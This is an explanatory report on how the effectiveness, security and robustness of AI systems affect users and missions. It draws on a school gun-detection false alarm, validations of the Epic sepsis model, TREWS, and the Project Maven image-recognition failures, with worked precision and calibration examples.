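# How the effectiveness, security and robustness of an AI system affect its users and missions

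## Effectiveness, security and robustness, and how a failure reaches the mission

Whether an organisation can rely on an artificial intelligence (AI) system depends on the system's effectiveness, security and robustness. Effectiveness is how well the system helps its real users do their job under real conditions. Security is its protection against people who want to misuse, corrupt or disable it. Robustness is its ability to maintain performance when circumstances vary. The mission is the job for which the organisation relies on the system. The term comes from the armed forces, but it also applies to a hospital treating patients or a railway carrying passengers. The end user is the person who operates the system or acts on what it produces, such as a nurse, an analyst or a boat crew.

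A fault in a model usually has to pass through several steps before it injures someone, and people or equipment can stop the failure at each step.

### What the terms mean

US government documents define these terms fairly exactly. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), a directive mainly intended to speed up the use of AI in defence and intelligence, defines robustness as the ability "to maintain a level of performance under a variety of circumstances", including those outside the intended operating conditions. It defines reliability as the ability to perform as required, without failure, "under given conditions". A vehicle detector built for desert roads is reliable if it works on them every day, and robust if it also works in snow.

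The same directive defines AI security as protection that ensures the confidentiality, integrity and availability of AI systems from design through deployment. Confidentiality means that outsiders cannot read the data or copy the model. Integrity means that nobody can alter either without permission, and availability means that the system runs when its users need it. The protection must also cover everything underneath the application, from the chips to the data pipelines.

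The directive does not define effectiveness. The Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024), which sets rules for testing equipment under realistic conditions, defines operational effectiveness as the degree to which "the unit equipped with the system" can carry out its missions, including where an enemy interferes or where other traffic crowds the radio spectrum. The definition is about the unit, meaning the soldiers together with their equipment. A model can get an excellent test score without helping the unit that uses it. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), a study for the US Air Force, describes operational testing similarly. Representative personnel use the system in its planned environment, and the testers measure whether they can accomplish the mission.

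A model can perform far better on its own than people do when they use it. Bean, Payne and colleagues, in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave ten medical scenarios to 1,298 people in the UK and asked them what might be wrong and where to seek help. Some participants could consult a chatbot, while a control group used whatever they would normally use at home. The chatbots named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when the researchers gave them the scenarios directly. People using the same chatbots named one in fewer than 34.5% of cases, and the control group had 1.76 times higher odds of doing so than the chatbot users.

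The transcripts partly explain this. Users often left out symptoms, so the chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in only about two thirds to three quarters of the conversations, and users then omitted many of those correct suggestions from their answers. Neither standard medical benchmarks nor tests with simulated patients predicted any of this. The models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) are now old, and the exact figures probably don't apply to current ones. The finding about benchmarks is harder to dismiss, because a newer model's higher exam score is the same kind of evidence that was misleading here.

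A system can have any two of the three properties and lack the third. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) describes a hypothetical AI assistant that recommends landing sequences to air traffic controllers. The assistant would be secure and robust if nobody could tamper with it and it performed equally well in fog and at Christmas, but it would still be ineffective if a busy controller needed too long to understand its recommendations.

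Suppose a camera system at the gate of a military base is effective and robust but not secure. The guards use it well, by day and night and in any weather, but the server that sends it updates still accepts the factory password, so anyone who knows the password can make the system ignore a particular lorry. A system that lacks only robustness might be a detector on a sealed network that crews like and use well, but whose training pictures all come from one desert. It stops working reliably when the unit moves north. The National Academies call it "a certainty" that models in the field will meet conditions absent from their training data and behave in unanticipated ways.

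These properties overlap in practice. Some models change their output sharply after a very small change in the input. Larwood and colleagues call this a lack of stability, and point out that adversarial attacks (inputs deliberately altered to fool a model) exploit a similar structure. Dust on a lens and an attacker's change to the input may therefore expose the same weakness. The Department of Defense defines a vulnerability as a weakness that "an actor or event could exploit or trigger", which covers both cases.

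### From a wrong output to harm

A failure that begins in the model typically passes through five steps: a wrong output, its presentation to the user, the user's decision, the effect on the mission, and harm to third parties. Larwood and colleagues recommend diagramming the whole chain of activity and tracing each possible failure back to its causes and forward to its effects, because a design can dampen or amplify a failure as it passes through. The Pentagon's version, a mission-based risk assessment, starts from what the mission needs.

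An incident at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, on 20 October 2025 went through every step. The county's schools use Omnilert, software that searches camera images for guns. According to Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), trained safety staff review each alert at once and either validate it and notify the police, or cancel it. Principals and some other staff receive the same alerts, but only for their awareness.

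At 7:04 p.m. the software produced an alert about a student, Taki Allen, who was holding a bag of chips. According to The Baltimore Banner, the state's inspector general for education traced the alert to the position and angle of the student's hand, while a company spokesperson blamed problems with the image, including the lighting on the bag. To stop a failure this early, engineers can require stronger evidence before an alarm goes out. They can also add hysteresis, which makes the output change only after a clear change in the input, so that it does not flicker when a reading hovers around the limit. But two unstable components in a row may amplify each other's errors. For problems that appear after fielding, the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which covers the testing of AI-enabled systems, mentions the ability to return to an earlier version or a safer mode.

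The Kenwood case went wrong at the second step, presentation. The reviewers cancelled the alert by 7:06, but fifteen people had received it, five in the school system and ten in the police department. One of them was the principal, who opened it as a text message, followed the link to the video and paused to enlarge the image. The inspector general found that zooming in on a phone screen could cause a user to overlook the cancellation text. The office recommended, among other remedies, that everybody use the Omnilert app so that they all see alerts in the same format.

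At 7:17 the principal, unaware of the cancellation, reported the alert to the school resource officer, a police officer assigned to the school. The district expects administrators to deal directly with its central security staff in such cases. This is misuse as Larwood and colleagues use the term, which means only that a person uses an output in a way the designer did not intend. Disuse means that a person ignores the output.

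Training is the obvious safeguard at this step, but the inspector general found that the district had held only a few meetings about the alert system and given no individual training. A user who knows the system well can stop a failure that earlier steps have let through, so the Department of Defense wants testers to evaluate whether users can recognise unexpected behaviour and react to it. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, makes this harder.

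The school day was over, so the resource officer called the local precinct. The first police officer reached the school at 7:23, responding, according to the school system's timeline, to a report of "a suspicious person with a weapon". Specialists had cancelled the alert seventeen minutes earlier, but it had still turned into a report about an armed person. The mission was to keep students safe, and the failure led to an armed response to a student who had a snack. At this point, a response that is easy to reverse, such as phoning the central office before anyone sends a patrol car, keeps a failure small.

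Police drew their guns on Allen, who according to the family is now in therapy and avoids the benches where it happened. At this last step, the software no longer has any influence, and the outcome depends on how the officers approach and whether somebody reaches them with the correction in time. School officials said that Omnilert had worked as intended. In a narrow sense they may be right, since the software flagged a possible gun and people checked it. But the system as a whole had a second route from the alert to the police, which bypassed the people whose job was to check.

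### Why rare targets produce so many false alarms

Staff in Baltimore County have received thousands of Omnilert alerts since 2023, and fewer than 1% of the alerts required a call to the police. The detector may be poor, but a fairly good one can produce similar numbers when the thing it looks for is rare enough.

Recall, also called sensitivity, is the share of real cases that the system detects. Precision is the share of its alarms that are correct. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that set off an alarm. The base rate is the share of everything the system examines that is a real case.

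Take an invented example. A military convoy uses a model that scans 1,000 vehicles along its route, and 10 of them are hostile. The model has a recall of 0.90, so it flags 9 of the 10. Its false-alarm rate is 0.05, which sounds low, but there are 990 harmless vehicles and 5% of 990 is about 49. The crew therefore gets about 58 alarms, of which 9 are right, and precision is about 15%. In general:

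precision = (recall × base rate) ÷ (recall × base rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − base rate))

The table shows the convoy as described, then the same model on roads with more or fewer hostile vehicles, and finally the original road in dust and fading light, where the model performs worse.

| Situation | Hostile vehicles per 1,000 | Recall | False-alarm rate | Alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
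| Original route | 10 | 0.90 | 0.05 | about 58 | about 15% |
| More dangerous route | 100 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 135 | about 67% |
| Quieter route | 1 | 0.90 | 0.05 | about 51 | about 2% |
| Original route, dust and dusk | 10 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 105 | about 6% |

The last three rows show distribution shift, a difference between the data on which developers trained and tested a model and the data it receives in use. On the more dangerous and the quieter route, only the base rate has changed. The model's recall is the same as in the test, but the probability that an alarm is correct has changed greatly. A precision figure from a test set with many hostile vehicles is therefore a poor guide to precision on a road with very few. In the dust, the pictures themselves differ from the training pictures, and the crew gets nearly twice as many alarms while the model misses four hostile vehicles instead of one.

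Accuracy, the percentage of all classifications that are correct, is even less helpful here. The convoy's model is about 95% accurate, but a broken model that never raises an alarm would be 99% accurate, because 990 of the 1,000 vehicles are harmless.

At a precision of 15%, if each alarm takes two minutes to check, the crew spends nearly two hours on the 58 alarms, including more than an hour and a half on harmless traffic. If the alarms come in random order, there is a chance of about 40% that the first five are all false, and some crews will have decided by then not to trust the tool. Yet the tool is useful, because it narrows 1,000 vehicles down to 58 and keeps 9 of the 10 hostile ones.

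*Development of Machine Learning Systems to Predict Cancer-Related Symptoms* describes a simulated warning system for cancer patients. Worsening nausea had a base rate of 9.2%. The alarms for it had a precision of 28.5% and a recall of 34.5%, so worsening nausea was about three times as likely after an alarm as it was overall, but the system still missed about two thirds of cases. The researchers had set the alarm for each symptom to go off 10% of the time. With nine symptoms, at least one alarm went off before 35.7% of treatments. When they instead applied one risk threshold to every symptom to hold alarms to 10% overall, the system produced no alarms for nausea or anxiety.

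Raising the detection threshold is the usual way to reduce false alarms, but it also lowers recall. *Sensor Modality Versus Pretraining for Recognising Bed-Exit–Relevant Postural Transitions* measures this effect using public recordings from wearable motion sensors of a kind that could warn nurses when a patient is leaving the bed. Going from a low threshold to a high one cut false alarms from 4.0 to 0.7 per hour, but reduced the share of bed exits detected from 94.1% to 87.0%. This looks like a good trade-off unless a patient falls during one of the additional exits that the model misses, about seven in every 100.

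### Trust, and who bears the consequences

Designers of safety alarms have generally chosen the low threshold. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* describes this as the fail-safe approach, in which the alarm goes off at the slightest deviation so as to miss as few critical events as possible. Most of the alarms turn out to be false. Operators then trust the system less, react more slowly and respond less often, which researchers call the "cry wolf" phenomenon. If the convoy's crew checks only six alarms in ten, it will find an average of 5.4 of the ten hostile vehicles, which lowers the unit's recall to 0.54 although the model's is still 0.90.

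It is unclear how strong the effect is. *Adjust for Trust (2025)* reports experiments in which people made a decision, saw an AI prediction and could then change their minds. The lower their trust, the more often they rejected advice they should have taken, with correlations between −0.74 and −0.90 depending on the task. This result does not show whether false alarms lower trust. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation (2025)* notes that many studies found false alarms more damaging to trust and performance than misses, but that most of them used difficult detection tasks. A study with easy errors found that false alarms and misses did similar damage to trust.

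The results of driving experiments are also mixed. In *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver*, participants ignored the warnings whether these were mostly right or often wrong, and some earlier simulator studies found that drivers complied about equally at very different false-alarm rates. Many false alarms do seem to make people tend to ignore a system, but the exact size of the effect for a new system can't be known without testing it on the people who will use it.

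A failure can have four kinds of consequences, which the convoy example illustrates. Users come to harm if the one hostile vehicle that the model missed attacks the convoy. The mission fails if the crew spends so long on alarms that the supplies arrive too late, even if nobody gets hurt. Outsiders, who never agreed to take part, come to harm if soldiers shoot at one of the roughly 49 harmless vehicles that the model flagged. And if the crew loses trust in the model and switches it off, they lose the nine correct warnings along with the false ones.

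These should be kept separate because one setting can improve the first and worsen the third. A lower threshold protects the crew but exposes more passing drivers. The right balance also depends on the job. On the convoy's road, either a miss or a false alarm can kill someone. For a system that detects people on a train track, a miss can also kill someone, but a false alarm leads to unnecessary braking and perhaps only a delay.

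Loss of trust is probably the easiest of the four to overlook, because nothing happens on the day users give up on the tool. *A Framework for Selecting and Assessing Wearable Sensors* describes a fishing boat off the coast of Scotland with a flood alarm that did not use AI. False alarms had woken the crew so often that they deactivated it. In April 2016 the boat flooded and three of the crew drowned.

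## The Epic sepsis alarm in American hospitals

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. About a third of the patients who die in American hospitals have it, and STAT's *In the battle of sepsis algorithms, performance alone doesn't predict victory* reports more than 350,000 deaths a year. Antibiotics and intravenous fluids work best when given early. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, each hour of delay in treatment is associated with a 4% rise in mortality. But early sepsis is easy to miss, because fever and a fast heartbeat are common in other illnesses. Software that checks every patient's record around the clock might catch cases that a busy nurse would miss.

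More than half of American hospitals and health systems use electronic records made by Epic Systems. In 2018 Epic released the Epic Sepsis Model, which runs inside those records. The first version was a penalised logistic regression, which multiplied each item it took from the record by a fixed weight, added up the results and converted the sum into a score from 0 to 100. The penalty keeps the weights small, so that chance patterns in the training data count for less. The software recalculated the score every 15 or 20 minutes throughout a patient's stay and produced an alert if the score was at or above the hospital's chosen threshold. Epic suggested a threshold between 5 and 8. Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's hospital system, chose 6.

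Epic built the model from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, Healthcare Innovation reported. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it before outsiders had tested it adequately.

### The Michigan test

In June 2021, Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan published such a test in *JAMA Internal Medicine*. They checked the model's scores for 27,697 adults over 38,455 hospital stays in 2018 and 2019 against who developed sepsis. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays (7%).

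At a threshold of 6, the model flagged 6,971 stays, or 18% of the total. Only 843 of these involved sepsis, so precision was 12%. The other 1,709 sepsis cases never triggered an alert, so recall was 33%. Singh pointed out in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that even staff who responded only to each patient's first alert would have to examine eight patients to find one with sepsis.

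The researchers also calculated the area under the curve, or AUC, which measures how well a model ranks patients. It is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen stay with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen stay without it. A perfect model has an AUC of 1, and random guessing has an AUC of 0.5. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan researchers found 0.63. A hospital can't improve the AUC by changing the threshold, because the AUC doesn't depend on it.

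Many of the 843 patients didn't need the alarm either, because clinicians were already treating them. Only 183 of them had not received antibiotics in time, or about one patient for every 38 alerts. MedCity News (2021) reported that the model found 7% of the patients whose sepsis clinicians had missed, but those 183 patients are 7% of all the sepsis cases.

Other hospitals got similar results on average. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled three studies and found an AUC of 0.65, with very large differences between sites. Some of these differences follow a pattern. Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of nine hospitals in which the model did worse where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several illnesses at once. This robustness problem therefore affects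 the hospitals with the most sepsis to detect.

### Why Epic's own figure was higher

Epic's calculation was not wrong, as Singh acknowledged, but it used a different definition of sepsis and its onset. The company had identified sepsis cases from billing codes, which hospitals and departments use inconsistently. It had also set the start of sepsis at the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory work. The model therefore learned to predict which cases of sepsis clinicians would recognise, and when.

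The model's inputs made this worse because they included antibiotic orders. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at 2:00 and orders antibiotics. The order enters the record, the score jumps at 2:15, and the patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis at 3:00. The model appears to have predicted sepsis 45 minutes in advance, but the doctor already suspected it. Researchers call this label leakage, which means that the data used to make a prediction already reflect the answer.

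In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) measured how much the timing of predictions matters. They scored the same model in three ways on 77,582 stays at Michigan Medicine, 4.9% of which involved sepsis. First they counted every prediction up to discharge. Then they counted only predictions made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. Finally, they counted only those made before clinicians showed any sign of acting on suspected sepsis by ordering antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test (a blood test that helps show how severe the illness is).

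| Predictions counted | AUC | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the sepsis criteria were met | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the first sign of treatment as well | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The result in the first row looks better than any Epic had advertised, and the result in the last row is no better than chance. The difference matters in most cases, because in 85% of the hospital stays with sepsis, clinicians had ordered at least one of the four items before the criteria were met.

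Leakage probably doesn't explain the whole drop. The record contains less information early in a stay, which makes prediction harder for any model. Kamran and colleagues checked this by building a simple model that did not use clinicians' orders. Its AUC also fell between the second and third tests, from 0.60 to 0.51, while Epic's fell from 0.62 to 0.47. So perhaps three fifths of the drop would have happened without leakage. The last test may also be a little too strict, because the first order was often a lactate test, which a doctor can order without a firm suspicion of sepsis. When the researchers excluded only predictions made after antibiotics or fluids had been ordered, the AUC was 0.55, which is still poor for an early warning system.

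### What the alerts did on the ward

At the rate in the 2021 study, the model would have newly flagged about 22 patients a day at Michigan Medicine, of whom fewer than three had or would develop sepsis. If a nurse or doctor needed ten minutes to rule out each of the others, staff would spend more than three hours a day on examinations that found no sepsis. Some of those patients might also get unnecessary antibiotics, and staff would have less time for septic patients the model had missed.

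In hospitals, the "cry wolf" effect is called alert fatigue. STAT reported that Epic's model sent so many alerts that doctors ignored them or hospitals turned them off.

False reassurance is harder to observe because it consists of something a nurse doesn't do. If staff assume that the software is monitoring for sepsis, they may check less carefully on a patient who has not set off an alert. In the Michigan data, sepsis occurred in 6.6% of all stays and in 5.4% of those without an alert, so a patient without an alert was only slightly less likely to have sepsis than the average patient. Neither Michigan study measured how often clinicians were falsely reassured.

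The evidence on treatment is more favourable to Epic than the accuracy figures suggest. In a randomised study at one emergency department, reported by ContagionLive, clinicians saw the model's alerts for 285 patients and gave standard care without them to another 313. Patients in the alert group received antibiotics sooner. But a retrospective analysis covered in Healio's *Use of EHR integrated sepsis model did not impact time to antibiotics* (2022) found no effect on timing in the emergency department. The randomised result is stronger evidence because patients were randomly assigned to the alert group, but it comes from a single site where pharmacists also received the alerts. Even an alert that comes too late to predict sepsis may speed up treatment if it also reaches the pharmacist preparing the drug.

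### Epic's reply and its second version

Epic disputed the 2021 study. As Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company said the researchers had used a hypothetical set-up without the tuning that hospitals do before going live. Epic argued that the researchers' threshold suited a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, while ward doctors and nurses would need a higher one. It added that the model would probably have found 183 patients whom clinicians might otherwise have missed.

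The last point is fair, and an alert could have mattered a great deal for those patients. The argument about thresholds is weaker, because a higher threshold would have reduced the false alarms but caused a model that already missed two thirds of cases to miss even more. The AUC would have stayed at 0.63.

Becker's Hospital Review's *Accuracy of Epic's sepsis model faces scrutiny* reports that when the 2024 study came out, the company cited other hospitals' experience of 44% lower odds of death from sepsis and antibiotics given about 40 minutes sooner. The randomised study makes the claim about antibiotics plausible. The fall in deaths is harder to attribute to the software, because hospitals that install an alarm may also be improving their sepsis care in other ways.

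By then Epic had replaced the model with a second version, which it began developing in February 2021, before the Michigan study appeared, and released in 2022. The new version uses gradient-boosted trees, a series of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. It also uses Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition based on organ dysfunction and suspected infection. STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms* reported that Epic now recommended training the model on each hospital's own data before clinical use.

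Some hospitals kept the old version, which did not improve with time. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model in 2 county emergency departments* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) tested it on data from 2023. Within six hours of an alert, recall was 14.7% and precision was 7.6%.

An evaluation of the second version in the emergency department followed in 2025. The first independent test at several health systems came in February 2026. By Epic's most recent count, 731 hospitals were already using the model. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) examined 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems. Wong had also led the 2021 study. To make the sites comparable, the researchers set each site's threshold so that the model detected 60% of the sepsis cases in the analysis.

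| Health system | Sepsis rate | AUC | Threshold for 60% recall | Precision | Sepsis cases left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 5.9% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 7.1% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15% |
| Emory | 3.7% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 10% |
| MetroHealth | 2.2% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20% |

The new model is clearly better than the old one, which had an AUC between 0.65 and 0.84 and a precision of 7% to 14% on the same patients. The new model also passed the test that the old one failed. When Wong and colleagues counted only predictions made before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, its AUC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90.

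The alarm still takes up a lot of staff time. A hospital has to deal with or silence 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case of sepsis that begins within the next 12 hours. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours reduces the number of alerts but does not make any alert more likely to be right. MetroHealth had the best AUC but lower precision than Oregon, because sepsis was much rarer at MetroHealth.

The last column of the table shows another gap. The model can't give a reliable score in the first hour without a blood count, so the researchers left out patients who became septic before they had a blood count. In Michigan, these patients were 30% of all sepsis cases. If the model detects 60% of the rest, it detects about 42% of the total.

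Even a correct alert may come after clinicians would have started treatment. At Emory, the median correct alert came 1.9 hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 criteria. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* found, in a survey of 153 clinicians, that they would start antibiotics an average of seven hours before the criteria were met. The 2026 study also did not test whether the new model saves lives.

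### TREWS and the claim of fewer deaths

Researchers at Johns Hopkins have the best-known evidence that a sepsis alarm might do so. Their Targeted Real-time Early Warning System, or TREWS, prompts a clinician to evaluate each alert and confirm or dismiss it. At five hospitals in the Baltimore and Washington area, it detected 82% of sepsis cases. Clinicians apparently did not ignore the system, since they evaluated 89% of its alerts. They confirmed 38% of those they evaluated.

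The main study ran from April 2018 to September 2020 and included 6,877 patients with sepsis whom TREWS had flagged. According to TechNewsLit, clinicians confirmed about 4,200 of the alerts within three hours and nearly 2,700 later. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism*, a review of sepsis research, reports that after adjustment for differences between the patients, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 5.1) among those whose alerts were confirmed within three hours, a relative reduction of 18.7%. Medical Xpress (2022) reported a difference of 4.5 points among patients whom the system had also marked as high-risk.

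If prompt confirmation caused the whole difference, it would save about one life for every 30 septic patients. But nobody assigned patients to a prompt or late response at random. Freethink's *A sepsis-catching AI has proven effective in hospitals* notes that an alert may go unconfirmed for more than three hours because the care team is too small or overwhelmed, and such a team may give worse care in other ways too. A doctor who already suspects sepsis may also confirm the alert at once, but would have treated the patient quickly without it. The comparison could instead understate the benefit if staff respond fastest to the patients who are most likely to die. The researchers adjusted for as many such factors as they could and describe the result as an association.

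Both groups in the study also had TREWS, so it compares fast and slow responses to an alarm. It can't show how the patients would have done with no alarm, or with the simple rule-based pop-up that TREWS replaced at the community hospital described in *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*. Everyone in the comparison had sepsis, so it leaves out any harm from false alarms to people who did not.

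Prompt responses probably help. Use of the tool was associated with antibiotic orders nearly two hours earlier, and an alarm is most likely to save lives by getting patients antibiotics sooner. The size of the benefit is much less certain, and several of the authors had financial ties to Bayesian Health, which sells the system's successor.

The US Food and Drug Administration cleared that successor in April 2026, and in September Bayesian Health (2026) announced that Medicare had approved an extra payment for its use. Clearance means the regulator considers a device substantially equivalent to one already on the market, which is a lower bar than proof that it reduces deaths. The summary that FDA (2026) published with its decision lists 115 inputs, including medications and orders for specialist consultations. These could reveal clinicians' suspicions to the model, as antibiotics did in Epic's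 first model, so a hospital should ask how well the device performs on predictions made before anyone places such an order.

### A trial with the alerts switched off

A hospital can find out much of this before it relies on a model by running a silent trial. The model scores live patient records, but the staff treating the patients don't see the scores. The hospital stores them and later compares them with what happened to the patients.

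Michigan Medicine could have collected useful evidence about the alarm in one month. At the rates in the 2021 study, that month would have included about 3,600 stays and 240 cases of sepsis. The alarm would have raised about 660 alerts, 80 of them correct, and missed 160 cases. The hospital's estimate of recall would normally have been within about six percentage points of the true 33%. By comparing the time of each alert with the time of the first antibiotic, the hospital could also have seen that only about 17 alerts were for septic patients who were not getting timely treatment. A small hospital with ten cases a month would need two years to collect as much evidence, and might do better to pool its results with similar hospitals.

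The same data would let a hospital test different thresholds at no risk to patients. This is essential for the second version, since a score of 14 in Michigan corresponded to a score of 37 at Emory. A silent trial would also show how many patients become septic before they have a blood count.

The best time for such a trial is before anyone sees an alert. Visible alerts can prompt doctors to order cultures and antibiotics, and under Sepsis-3 those orders help determine who counts as a sepsis case. The model may therefore look more accurate than it is. Wong and colleagues acknowledged this risk in their study. They would have preferred to test both versions silently, but the hospitals already depended on the alerts for patient care.

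A silent trial can't test whether nurses will trust the alerts, how soon they will tire of them, or whether patients will get antibiotics faster. To find out, a hospital has to show the alerts for randomly chosen patients and withhold them for the rest, as the emergency department in the randomised study did.

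## Military image recognition outside its test conditions

Developers train and test military image-recognition models mostly on pictures from places where the forces already operate, because an army can't collect many pictures of an enemy's newest missile before a war and may never find out what a blurred shape in a drone video was. The tests may therefore not show how well a model would work in a war somewhere else.

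The best-known American effort is Project Maven, which Deputy Defense Secretary Robert Work established in April 2017. US drones were filming far more video than anyone could watch. *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) describes five people who stared at one screen all day and still missed a lot. Trajectory Magazine's *Acquiring Algorithmic Aptitude* (2017) reports that adding 1,000 analysts was considered unrealistic. Maven's chief, Marine Colonel Drew Cukor, instead had companies including Google train software to pick out objects in the video. After employees protested, Google decided in 2018 not to renew its contract. Palantir later built the Maven Smart System, which puts the detections on a digital map together with other intelligence.

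### How a detection model works

A detector receives an image as a grid of numbers giving each pixel's brightness and colour. Layers of small filters run over the grid. The early layers respond to edges and patches of colour, and later ones combine these into larger patterns, such as a row of wheels or a gun barrel. For each object it finds, the model produces a box, a label such as "tank" and a confidence score, and the software shows the boxes that score above a threshold. According to *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, yellow outlines on Maven's map mark potential targets, and blue ones mark friendly forces, schools, hospitals and other no-strike zones.

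People label the objects in a large number of images, and the training software adjusts the filters until the model's boxes and labels match theirs, so bad labels produce a bad model. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a 2026 book about Maven, told The Wire China that its first labellers were volunteers from the armed services. They labelled inconsistently, and some got so frustrated that they wrote expletives on the images.

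Training favours any pattern that separates the labelled objects from the rest of the pictures, even one a person would never use. If every tank in the training pictures stands on sand, dark metal against pale ground is a useful cue, but it helps little in a forest. Snow covers outlines, dust blurs edges, and camouflage breaks up a vehicle's shape.

The viewing angle matters because a missile launcher seen from the side is a long tube above a row of wheels, but from directly overhead the wheels are hidden and it might look like a lorry. In C4ISRNET's *Differentiating a port from a shipyard is a new kind of problem*, competitors in a recognition contest suggested that some objects have no distinguishing features in a satellite image. Changing the sensor also changes the pixel values. An infrared camera records heat, so a tank with a warm engine looks bright and a cold one may be almost invisible.

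*Point, click, destroy*, a review of Manson's book, reports that Maven's early models labelled clouds over Somalia as flying school buses and trees in Afghanistan as people. Standard test sets may not reveal such weaknesses because, as MIT's *Image recognition accuracy* explains, they contain too many easy images.

### The Air Force experiment and calibration

In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior Air Force intelligence official, described a test of an experimental target-recognition program. According to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the program performed well when it had to find a single surface-to-surface missile using a sensor with an oblique view. When it had to find several missiles using a different sensor, almost directly overhead, it was right about 25% of the time but reported 90% confidence. Simpson called it "confidently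 wrong" and blamed the training data.

Simpson was describing a test, although Air Force Times later wrote that the 25% came from "real conditions". Defense One's report doesn't give the number of images or make clear whether 25% was the share of missiles found or the share of detections that were correct. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles changed together, so these figures don't show how much the angle alone mattered.

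Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If a well-calibrated model makes 100 detections at 90% confidence, about 90 of them are correct. If Simpson's figure refers to detections, only about 25 in 100 were correct, 65 percentage points below the 90% confidence. Calibration is separate from accuracy, so a model that is right a quarter of the time would be perfectly calibrated if it stated 25% confidence.

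To measure calibration, testers can sort detections into groups with similar confidence and compare each group's average confidence with the share that turned out to be correct:

calibration error = sum over all groups of (share of detections in the group × difference between average confidence and share correct)

Suppose a model makes half its detections at 90% confidence and the other half at 60%. If 80% of the first half and 60% of the second half are correct, the calibration error is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0, or 5 percentage points.

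A model can be very confident about a picture unlike any it was trained on because of how it calculates confidence. Many image models give each possible label a raw score, raise the number *e* (about 2.72) to the power of each score, and divide each result by the total. With raw scores of 4 for "missile", 1 for "lorry" and 1 for "background", the confidence in "missile" is 54.6 ÷ (54.6 + 2.7 + 2.7), or 91%. This calculation does not measure whether the picture resembles the training pictures. An unfamiliar rectangle may happen to activate the missile filters more than the others and produce the same scores, in which case the model will label it a missile with 91% confidence.

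Developers can reduce overconfidence by dividing all the raw scores by a constant. Dividing by 2 lowers the 91% to 69%. They choose the constant using test images, though, and one that works for oblique views may be wrong for vertical ones. More varied training pictures would help more, but an adversary's missiles are much harder to photograph from every side than pedestrians are, so researchers increasingly add artificial images.

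A confident wrong answer usually harms an operator more than an uncertain one, because the operator uses the confidence to decide what to check. Suppose a team checks every detection below 80% confidence and forwards the rest unchecked. The model makes 100 detections, of which 25 are real missiles. If it reports 25% confidence for each, the team checks all 100, which takes more than three hours at two minutes each. If it reports 90%, the team checks none and forwards all 100, including 75 false targets.

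Unjustified confidence can also outweigh good evidence. A confidence of 90% means odds of 9 to 1 that the object is a missile, but the true odds in this example are 1 to 3. Suppose the analyst then receives a heat image that is three times as likely if the object is a lorry than if it is a missile. The analyst should divide the odds of a missile by three. An analyst who believed the model would get 3 to 1 and still be 75% sure of a missile, but the correct result is 1 to 9, or 10%.

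Breaking Defense (2025) reports that subtle errors in AI-drafted military plans, such as a sensor unsuited to the weather, are harder to catch than blatant ones and take more expertise to correct.

### How accurate Maven has been

Maven's team had models running in Somalia by the end of 2017, as Work had asked. Kraus (2026) recounts in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* that the special operators there found the software useless and disconnected it. They later found some use for it with a contractor's help, and during one raid it detected a person hiding in bushes whom all the human screeners had missed. More than half of its detections were still wrong.

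The models performed worse in new terrain. Manson told The Wire China that accuracy fell to 30% or lower in the Philippines, where the objects were different and the background was mostly green. In Ukraine in 2022, the models failed to recognise tanks, or objects in snow, and couldn't distinguish an intact tank from one with its turret blown off. Detection scores fell to between 10% and 30%. The Americans collected new satellite images, many showing the Russian column on the road to Kyiv, and had the companies retrain the models. The scores then began to recover.

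The National Academies concluded from Maven that developers must retrain models when operating conditions change. But retraining takes time. By Kraus's account, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps wasn't frequently passing possible targets to the Ukrainians until May, about three months after the invasion. In a shorter war, the retrained model might be ready only after the most important battles.

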